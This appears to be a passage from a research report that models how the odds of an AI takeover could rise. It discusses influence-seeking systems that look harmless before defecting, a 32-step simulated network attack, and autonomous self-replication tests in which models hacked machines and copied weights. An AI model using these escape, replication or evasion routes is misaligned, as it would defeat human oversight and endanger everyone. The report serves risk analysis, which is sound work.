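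Even a large lead in software may not quickly produce military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe for the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed slowly, so even a highly intelligent AI might be unable to manufacture enough of them in time. On this view, the stock of weapons limits how quickly greater capability becomes power. It would be less of a limit if an AI could take over existing weapons, or get people to use them on its behalf. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow that an AI's lead could be large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, through new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions.

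Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They too separate capability from power, and describe the slow steps between the two. A new method has to become a usable product before people can adopt it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, since an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with more important ones. A leap in capability would then barely change the odds of a successful takeover until people chose to give AI more access, and they could stop at any stage.

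This is probably the strongest reason to expect a gradual rise, because it holds even if capability jumps. But it describes adoption on average, and a takeover would start wherever adoption is fastest. AI companies give their own models early access to code and computing power, which could help an AI escape control. An AI attempting a takeover could also steal access instead of waiting for it. Access also often comes in large steps. When a company puts an agent in charge of an important system, the agent's power increases at once, even though its capability stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor have since agreed, in a joint statement with some of their critics, that AI able to match people at all mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon.

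In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as separate conditions for a catastrophe that AI causes autonomously. If strategic competence is separate from capability at tasks, an AI could be an outstanding programmer and still be poor at running a campaign that opponents are trying to stop. They warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction.

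Separating the conditions gives the gradual view some support. They have different causes, and people control several of them, so they are unlikely to all arrive at once. But if five are already in place, how suddenly the odds rise depends on how suddenly the sixth arrives. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely this case is.

Sienicki and Sienicki also define a gap between AI's capabilities and humans' capacity to control it, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), which widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed measure. They note that a widening gap can still be safe if safeguards have enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Steady progress in both capabilities and control is therefore weak evidence of how close control is to failing.

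### A gradual build-up with a sudden end

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how things might go wrong gradually at first, but not throughout. At first, AI spreads through society and pursues goals that are easy to measure. Companies maximise profit, increasingly by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce reported crime by hiding crimes. Human reasoning slowly loses its influence, and there may be no moment when people agree that something has gone wrong.

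In the second part of the account, training also produces some AI systems that seek influence. These would do well in training, because good performance helps them gain influence. At first they make themselves useful and look harmless, while society comes to depend on them. Eventually humans could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at around the same time. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling what comes after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong and make the crisis worse, which causes more systems to fail.

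A takeover can be sudden even if the odds of success rise gradually. An attempt with a 30% chance of success and one with a 90% chance could both be over in an afternoon. In Christiano's story, recovery gradually becomes harder, but the AI systems' behaviour changes abruptly.

The crisis also temporarily weakens human defences, which raises the odds of success for an AI at any given level of capability. An AI with a 20% chance in quiet times might have a 60% chance in the worst week of a war. If it can wait for that week, the relevant figure is 60%, and an estimate based on normal conditions would be much too low. If such a crisis begins in one year out of ten, an AI that waits a decade has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one.

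Christiano also doesn't think slow change guarantees useful warnings. He expects some smaller failures along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. Without a clear warning, they may not be willing to pay for expensive precautions.

On this view, the odds of a successful takeover rise largely because society depends more and more on automation. That dependence could keep growing even if AI stopped improving, as organisations handed more work to the systems they already had. The odds would then rise without any increase in AI capability.

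### When nobody attempts a takeover

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could permanently lose control without any AI trying to take it. This is a more basic problem for the success curve, because there would be no takeover attempt whose odds it could plot. The paper argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people's interests. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, this could happen even if individual AI systems behave as people intend, because competition pushes humans to keep handing over power.

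This is arguably still a takeover even though people choose each step, because the result could be against the wishes of nearly everyone involved. In the same way, a fishing fleet can destroy a fishery that all its captains wanted to keep.

A better response may be to ask instead how likely humans would be to regain control if they tried, since that probability exists even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly count delegating decisions to AI as permanent disempowerment only once humans have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it.

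People's chance of taking back control could fall slowly as they lose the skills and positions they would need, but they might discover this suddenly. *What failure looks like* describes military leaders who still have formal authority, but the automated systems that now do most of the military's work ignore their order. The leaders may panic and respond forcefully, but their response has to go through the same systems.

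## The view that smooth progress produces a steep S-shaped curve

Even if AI systems got steadily better at every skill a takeover needs, the odds of success could stay near zero for years and then climb quickly. This could happen for two reasons. First, a plan with many steps fails if any step fails, so a small cut in each step's error rate can make the whole plan much more likely to succeed. Second, in a contest, a modest lead over the opponent can be enough to win almost every time.

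Nobody has measured how long the odds of a successful takeover would take to rise from 10% to 90%. The odds and time spans below are this report's own rough calculations from published formulas and test results.

### Plans with many steps

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 32 steps, it works 3% of the time if p is 0.90, 19% if p is 0.95 and 72% if p is 0.99. An AI that gets nine steps in ten right would look competent at any single step but would almost never complete the whole plan.

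A long plan has about a 10% chance of success if the AI would make an average of 2.3 errors over the whole plan, and a 90% chance if it would make about 0.1. To climb the steep part of the curve, from 10% to 90%, the AI has to cut its error rate by a factor of roughly 22, which means halving it about four and a half times.

This number hardly depends on how long the plan is. For a 32-step plan, the error rate per step has to fall from 6.9% to 0.33%. For a 320-step plan, it has to fall from 0.72% to 0.033%. Longer plans therefore move the steep part of the curve toward more reliable systems without making it steeper. The units problem arises again here, because the longer plan's curve does look steeper on a plain scale of reliability per step. Its whole rise happens between 99.3% and 99.97%, a band about a tenth as wide as the one for 32 steps.

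Halvings are the more useful unit if AI progress cuts error rates by a steady proportion, and some evidence suggests it does. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) points out that if AI agents' risk of failure halved every seven months, the length of task they can complete would double every seven months at any required success rate. That matches what METR found at success rates of both 50% and 80%.

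The curve rises faster from 10% to 50%, which takes 1.7 halvings, than from 50% to 90%, which takes 2.7. The bottom of the curve is more worrying, because an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of completing a long plan is only 2.6 halvings away from a one-in-ten chance. People who waited for the odds to become noticeable before taking them seriously would have little warning.

The curve is even steeper if the AI can try more than once. If it can make ten independent attempts and needs only one success, each attempt needs about a 1% chance for the overall odds to be 10%, and about a 21% chance for them to be 90%. For a long plan, going from 1% to 21% takes about 1.5 halvings of the error rate per step, compared with about 4.5 to go from 10% to 90% on a single attempt. Real attempts would not be independent, though. An AI that lacks a necessary skill will fail ten times for the same reason,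 and humans who notice the first failure may not allow a second attempt. Ten attempts is probably too many to assume for something as conspicuous as a takeover, but it might be reasonable for the quiet early steps.

### Contests

Multiplying step reliabilities accounts for the opponent only as a source of errors. Economists who study conflict use a *contest success function*, a formula that turns two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. The survey *Economics of Conflict* compares its role to that of the production function, which turns inputs into output. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) considers battles, election campaigns, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings, and distinguishes two forms of the function. A side's chance of winning can depend on either the ratio of the two strengths or the difference between them.

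In the ratio form, if the AI side has strength A and the human side has strength H,

P(AI wins) = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Hᵐ).

The exponent m measures the contest's decisiveness, or how much an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. An AI side that is twice as strong as the humans wins 67% of the time if m is 1 and 94% of the time if m is 4. To raise its chance of winning from 10% to 90%, the AI has to multiply its relative strength by 81 if m is 1, by 9 if m is 2, and by 3 if m is 4. Only relative strength matters, so the odds would stay the same if human defences improved as fast as the AI.

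The steepness of the curve in this model depends on m, and nobody knows what m would be for a takeover. One reason to expect a high value is that a long conflict consists of many encounters. Suppose that m is 1 in each encounter, that the encounters are independent, and that whichever side wins most of 25 encounters wins the conflict. Luck tends to average out over that many encounters, so the AI's chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% with less than a threefold increase in its relative strength, compared with 81-fold for a single encounter. If early wins also bring resources that help with later ones, the curve would be even steeper. If the humans only need to win once, for example by cutting power to the right data centres, their odds are better and the model should not be based on who wins most encounters.

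In the difference form, the AI's chance of winning depends on A − H. Elo chess ratings are an example. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Ignoring draws, a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning takes a gain of about 763 points, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A chess program that gained 50 points a year on a fixed opponent would need about 15 years to do this, so an S-shaped curve can rise very slowly.

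The ratio and difference forms are closely related. If every 400 Elo points count as a tenfold increase in strength, the Elo formula becomes the ratio form with an exponent of 1. The choice between the forms matters once someone specifies how strength grows. Suppose the AI side's strength doubles every four months while the humans' stays at 100. Under the ratio form, the AI side's chance of success takes about 25 months to rise from 10% to 90% if m is 1, and about six months if m is 4. Under a difference form in which the AI side has a 10% chance at a strength of 90 and a 90% chance at 110, the same rise takes about five weeks.

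Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that the ratio form follows from a few axioms, including that multiplying both sides' strengths by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. Under the difference form, the odds stay the same when both sides gain the same amount of strength. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) gives axioms for that form. We can't determine from these axioms which form a conflict with AI would follow. The contest argument makes a steep curve plausible but doesn't establish how steep it would be.

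### From steepness to months

The argument from many steps has better empirical support, because researchers have measured how AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ord noticed that METR's early data roughly fit a simple rule, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. Under this rule, the 50% time horizon works like a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

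Under that rule, the chance of completing a plan of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% while the time horizon doubles about four and a half times. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the doubling time for METR's 80% horizon since late 2024 at 4.2 months, or 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. At one doubling every four months, the rise takes about 18 months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that rate, a developer would release about six models during the rise and could study each of them.

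A forecaster could be badly wrong about the length of a takeover plan and still get the same 18 months for the rise in its odds of success. If the plan needs 10,000 hours of skilled human work instead of 1,000, the rise begins about 13 months later but takes just as long.

METR's measurements imply a flatter curve than constant risk does. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. Constant risk would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve with an adjustable slope, and a gap as wide as Opus 4.5's implies that raising the success rate from 10% to 90% takes about 11 doublings of the horizon, or 3.6 years. Most earlier models had a narrower gap. In METR's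 original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons.

Ord has since changed his mind about constant risk. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, the shape, that describes whether risk rises or falls as a task goes on. A shape of 1 means constant risk, and a value below 1 means that an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Ord writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he was convinced by the estimates for AI agents, which cluster around 0.6 and were below 1 for every model. The figure for humans was about 0.37.

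The table converts these slopes into time, using both the recent doubling time of about four months and the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper.

| Basis for the slope | Doublings from 10% to 90% | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 4.45 | 18 months | 31 months |
| 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 6.3 | 25 months | 44 months |
| Weibull shape of 0.6 | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
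| 80% horizon a sixth of the 50% horizon | 8.2 | 33 months | 57 months |
| Opus 4.5 on the original tasks | 10.8 | 43 months | 76 months |

These conversions assume that as models improve, the curve moves towards longer tasks but keeps its shape. That seems about right so far. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, and Ord notes that the Weibull shape has barely changed as models have improved. METR (2026) found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results better than fitting a separate slope to each.

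The Opus 4.5 figure is the least reliable in the table. METR's fitting method at the time made all its curves slightly too flat, a mistake it fixed in March 2026. A few careless failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve a great deal. When METR treated Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. By the same arithmetic as in the table, this cuts the rise from about 11 doublings to between six and seven. METR (2026) explains that the 80% horizon isn't really a separate measurement, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers has to fit both easy and hard tasks.

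A flatter curve gives people more time between 10% and 90%, but it also means that the odds start rising from near zero much earlier. Suppose an AI with a 12-hour horizon attempts a plan 32 times as long, which would take a skilled person about ten weeks. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout the plan, the AI's chance of success is one in four billion. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 it is about 0.4%, and with METR's curve at Opus 4.5's slope it is about 12%. Ord makes a similar point about very high success rates, where the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. There isn't yet enough data to tell which curve is right.

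### One plan and an average of many

All of these slopes come from averages over many tasks, but a takeover would be one particular plan, and the slope for an average can be much flatter than the slope for any single task. Suppose two plans are the same length, but one carries 16 times as much risk per hour. If risk is constant within each plan, an AI's chance of completing either one rises from 10% to 90% in about four and a half doublings, with the rise for the riskier plan coming four doublings later. The average of the two chances takes seven doublings to rise from 10% to 90%. If each doubling takes four months, the average takes 28 months to make that rise, while the chance for each plan takes about 18.

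Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, writing that mixing easier and harder tasks would make risk appear to fall as tasks went on, even if it was constant within every task. Tasks that take humans the same time do seem to vary widely in how hard they are for AI. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted a statistical model that lets difficulty vary between tasks of equal length. For the newest AI model, the horizon was about 110 minutes for 80% success on a task of typical difficulty, but only about five minutes for an 80% chance of success on a task picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes, and its researchers replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% success, so the curve for a typical task must be much steeper than the curve for a random one.

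Cybersecurity tests may show the same pattern. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall increase looks gradual, but for some of the challenges that only Astra solved, the chance of success may have risen from almost zero to near certainty.

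Repeating the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. If two runs of a task nearly always end the same way, most tasks must be either well within the agent's ability or well beyond it, and the curve for each task is steep. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tests this by comparing the curve for succeeding once with the curve for succeeding twice in a row. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task, so the two curves are one doubling of task length apart. If the two runs always ended the same way, the curves would coincide. In METR's data, the median distance for the leading models was about 0.5 doublings on the newer set of tasks and 0.4 on the original set.

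If the same tasks stay hard for each new model, and progress only increases the length of task it can handle, those distances imply that the odds for a single plan would go from 10% to 90% in about two doublings, or seven to nine months. That is far less than the 3.6 years that Opus 4.5's slope suggests. The estimate is also fragile, because Zhao's result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that repeated runs are independent. The result also weakened when he used only tasks that humans had completed under timed conditions. He could then no longer rule out constant risk for any leading model on the newer set of tasks, though he still could for three of the five on the original set. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI tools did much of the derivation. But his more basic result, that a curve fitted across different tasks can't show that risk falls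 as an agent works through any one of them, follows from established mathematics and seems hard to dispute.

An AI planning a takeover would also presumably choose the plan it was most likely to complete. The average success rate over all plans of that length would therefore understate the AI's chances, as well as rise too gradually with capability. Human forecasters wouldn't know which plan the AI would choose, which is another reason their estimates could be smoother than the true odds.

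### A 32-step network attack

A better test is to give the same long plan to a series of improving models, as AISI has done with a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". Its 32 steps run from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs. No model had finished it before, so all ten of Opus 4.6's runs must have fallen short.

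The average number of steps completed rose by about 40%, while the share of complete attacks rose from zero to 30%. This is roughly what we would expect if the odds of success compound across steps.

The simple model of independent errors gives a more exact prediction, which fits the results less well. If every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first error, an average of 16 steps implies that Opus 4.6 got 95.3% of steps right and should have finished about 22% of its runs, or two out of ten. It finished none, which would happen about 9% of the time if the prediction were right. For Mythos Preview, an average of 22 steps implies 97.6% reliability and complete attacks in 46% of runs, so its actual three out of ten is slightly low but unsurprising. Both AIs finished less often than predicted, but with so few runs this is only weak evidence against the independent-error model.

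The assumption most likely to be wrong is that every step is equally hard. A model that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed at the 17th would also average 16, but it would never finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar case, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 follows Opus 4.6's path as far as step 11 and then stalls. AISI says it can't tell from such results whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going.

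If one or two hard steps hold a model back, they act like Yudkowsky and Soares's missing piece, and the odds that the whole attack succeeds will rise about as suddenly as the model gains the missing skill. If the model can't sustain long plans, each step is slightly less likely to succeed, and the calculation with pⁿ is a better guide.

The odds have risen quickly since then. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten runs. Under constant risk and a four-month doubling time, going from 10% to 60% should take almost nine months, but AISI published the newer results in May 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 came out. The curve for the first attack may therefore be steeper than constant risk implies. But AISI also says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5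 far outpaced its earlier trend for cyber tasks, so capability may have grown faster than usual. Three months of results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Luck could also explain some of it. Two sets of ten runs by an unchanged model would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5 scored two out of ten in the first results, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and three out of ten in AISI's later post.

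The independent-error model also leaves out recovery from mistakes. In AISI's simulation, an AI can try again after a failed action until it uses up its budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write). Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. METR's researchers noticed in 2025 that newer AIs were much better at adapting to a mistake, whereas older ones would repeat the failed action. Hamilton compares this to large, long-lived mammals, which have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells, since they would otherwise die of cancer before reaching maturity.

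Retries can greatly improve the odds. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 32-step plan in 3% of its attempts. If it can try every step twice, and the second try is independent of the first, it gets 99% of steps right and finishes the plan 72% of the time. Retries also steepen the curve, because halving the error rate on each try cuts the chance of failing a step to a quarter. The chance of finishing the plan then rises from 10% to 90% in just over two halvings of that error rate. Retries don't help if the AI fails because it doesn't know how to do the step.

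Whether an AI gets a second try depends largely on its opponents. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so it tested how the chance of success compounds over a long plan but hardly tested how an AI fares against opponents. Against defenders who respond to the first alert, the same AI's chance of success could fall back to something like 3%. Defenders who do this well lower the odds and flatten the curve, but an AI that learned to make mistakes without setting off alerts could still retry.

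## Does the ability to copy itself create a threshold?

An AI capable of *autonomous replication* could set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help, so switching off any one computer would not stop it. The number of copies would grow whenever new ones appeared faster than people removed old ones. A neutron chain reaction has the same kind of threshold, and a simple model shows how much of a jump such a threshold can produce.

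### Copying and removal

Suppose that each running copy establishes b new copies a month, and that people remove copies at a rate of d per copy per month, so that a copy lasts 1/d months on average. The average number of new copies that one copy establishes before it is removed, its *reproduction number*, is then b/d. After t months, N copies become an average of N × e^((b − d)t), so the population grows if the reproduction number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Only copies that can make further copies should count towards b, because offspring that cannot reproduce add nothing to fitness (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*).

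Even above the threshold, a line of copies can die out through bad luck, for example if someone removes the first copy before it has made a second. Let q be the chance that the line descending from one copy dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the creation of another copy, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So

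q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. Below the threshold, the line always dies out. Above it, the smaller solution, q = d/b, applies, so the chance of survival is 1 − d/b. The table gives values for d = 1.

| New copies per month (b) | Average population | Chance that one line survives | Chance that at least one of 50 lines survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Halves in about 7 months | 0% | 0% |
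| 1.01 | Grows tenfold in about 19 years | 1% | 39% |
| 1.1 | Grows tenfold in about 23 months | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | Grows tenfold in about 2.3 months | 50% | Almost 100% |

For a single copy, the chance of survival rises continuously from zero, and b has to increase ninefold to take it from 10% to 90%. With 50 independent starts, b has to increase by only about 4.5% for the same rise. The curve is still continuous, but anyone testing a series of AI models would probably see the chance of survival jump from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

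Crossing the threshold changes much less in the short run. At b = 1.1, a population of 50 copies would take about eight years to reach a million. Outbreaks can already be large just below the threshold. One copy leads to an average total of 10 copies at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99 before the line dies out. As b rose, observers would see outbreaks get bigger and last longer well before one became permanent.

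### Hardware, removal and shared weaknesses

The model assumes that copies never run out of computers. If only K computers are suitable, and attempts to use an occupied one fail, each copy makes new copies at a rate of b × (1 − N/K) when N copies exist. Growth stops when this rate falls to d. Copies then occupy a share 1 − d/b of the computers, which is 9% at b = 1.1d and 50% at b = 2d. The eventual size of the population therefore also rises from zero without a jump as b rises above d.

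A constant removal rate is unrealistic too. A handful of copies might escape notice, while thousands would probably provoke a coordinated response. If that response doubled d from 1 to 2, a population with b = 1.1 would shrink by 90% in about two and a half months. But large numbers could also overwhelm the people removing them. Suppose they can clean no more than 1,000 computers a month. With b = 0.9, a small population would die out, but one of more than about 1,100 copies would keep growing. This tipping point depends on the number of copies, not on how capable each one is.

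The 99% figure for 50 starts also depends on each start succeeding or failing independently, which is doubtful for identical copies. If defenders have a 50% chance of finding one fix that removes every copy, the chance that any line survives is at most 50%, however many lines there are. Hintze adds that an AI that copies its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) exactly can't evolve, because natural selection has no variation to act on.

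Identical copies can still behave differently. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that uses AI to work out a new attack for each target. Traditional worms such as WannaCry relied on predetermined flaws, so people could halt them by fixing those flaws. A worm that adapts to each machine doesn't depend on any single flaw, so fixing one wouldn't stop it.

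### Tests of the separate parts

In 2025, researchers could not yet test the whole process of autonomous replication well, so AISI's *RepliBench* tested its parts. It divides the process into four abilities: getting the model's weights, deploying them on new computers, obtaining the money or computing power to run copies, and keeping access to those computers while evading human control. AISI wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these abilities and tested seven leading models in isolated environments, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors.

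The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. A model had ten attempts at a task and needed only one success, so a score of 50% would mean only about a 7% chance of success per attempt if the attempts were independent. The models were good at navigating the websites of cloud companies and handling cryptocurrency. They all failed a simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments or to get past realistic protections on model weights.

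AISI deliberately concluded only that a model probably can't replicate itself if it can't do the component tasks. A model that can do all of them might still fail at the whole process, because small chances of error add up over a long chain of steps.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports that the success rate in AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. The tests took place in controlled settings, so a 60% success rate doesn't mean that copies would have a 60% chance of surviving on real computers whose owners are trying to remove them.

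*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", lower than its rating for strategic deception. Two studies met the review's criteria, and their results conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The tests published since then are considerably stronger.

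### Tests of the whole process

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, instructed AI agents to break into a computer, install a model there and get it running. Success rates rose sharply within a year. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs where the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so counting refusals as failures would lower its success rate to 15%.

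The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an openly available Qwen model instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one high-end chip, succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

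The results for the three Claude models show how uneven progress on the separate steps can produce a steep rise. Each figure in the middle columns is the share of runs that passed a step, out of those that reached it.

| Model | Took control of the computer | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy responded | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
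| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 81% | 23% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |

Opus 4.5 was already good at every step except the last. If it had matched Opus 4.6 on that step alone, its overall success rate would have been about 60% instead of 16%. This is a real example of the missing-piece argument, and Opus 4.6 supplied the missing piece within three months. It also shows that an overall score can hide how close an AI is to reliable replication, since Opus 4.5 was much closer than one would guess from its 16% success rate.

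The researchers had made breaking in easy in these tests. Each target had one simple flaw, lacked the usual layers of defence, such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where real systems rarely would. The agents also knew which computer to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which breaking in was the hardest step because the agent had ready-made tools for copying itself. It found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Neither experiment tested agents when both breaking in and copying were hard.

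Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thinks that sending around 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would almost certainly get the AI caught. Air and colleagues reply that such large transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

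### What the results imply for the reproduction number

The reproduction number depends on both the success rate and how many attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. Figures from Air and colleagues allow a rough calculation. A copy that lasted ten days and made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts. At a 33% success rate, it would establish about 80 new copies, far above the threshold of one.

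That would be the reproduction number if every computer were as suitable and as badly defended as those in the test. It falls to 1 if only one in 80 of the computers that a copy tries meets that description. If O'Reilly is right that defenders would catch each copy within a day, about one in eight would have to meet it for the reproduction number to reach 1. Raising the success rate on easy targets from 33% to 81% multiplies the reproduction number by about two and a half, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many real computers are within reach. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding computers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with powerful enough chips.

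Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from its tests. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a scenario in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which means the population doubles about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. If only 1,000 computers were suitable, growth at that rate would stop after about nine hours.

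The number of computers a model can copy itself to could rise suddenly if models could run on household devices instead of needing data-centre chips, which are relatively scarce. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study done at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a small model with nine billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

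The much larger GLM-5.2 did manage the whole sequence in a simplified test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that it spread a model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. But the devices had deliberately been left open to intrusion, and the model it installed was far smaller than GLM-5.2 itself, which has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout. So none of the models tested was both small enough to fit on the devices and able to carry out the process reliably.

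Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that such a replicator might be slow, taking days to double in number. It could still be above the threshold, because the population grows whenever the rate at which each copy makes new ones (b) exceeds the rate at which copies are lost (d). Copies on television boxes could last a long time, since people rarely inspect them. If copies lasted a year on average and the population doubled every five days, the reproduction number would be about 50.

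Speed would still limit what the copies could do. Zhou and Freeman's team ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes, and Tom's Hardware reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, writing a million tokens would take a month.

Most of these tests also had no removal process, so they measured b and left d at zero. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test with one, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to reclaim computing resources. Tests like this come closer to measuring a reproduction number, although an automated routine is much easier to withstand than people trying to eliminate every copy.

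### Survival is not control

If AI copies spread so widely that nobody could eliminate them, they would be out of human control, but that alone wouldn't give them power over people. Computer viruses have survived for decades without gaining such power. AISI's examples of the harm that replicating AI might do range from a nuisance, like a particularly bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and even those attacks fall far short of takeover.

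The effect of the replication threshold on the odds of a successful takeover depends on what the surviving copies could do. Suppose an AI that humans can switch off has a 1% chance of taking over, and one with a lasting population of copies has a 3% chance. Even if crossing the threshold raises the chance of a lasting population from zero to 99%, the odds of takeover rise by only about two percentage points. If a lasting population instead had a 50% chance of taking over, the odds would rise by about 49 points.

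The best reason to expect a large effect is that replication gives an AI more tries. In the earlier example of a campaign, each try had a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of getting the AI caught, so its overall chance of success was 10%. If enough copies survived elsewhere that only one in nine catches ended the campaign, its overall chance would be 50%. This assumes later tries have the same odds as the first, but humans who had caught a hostile AI would presumably strengthen their defences.

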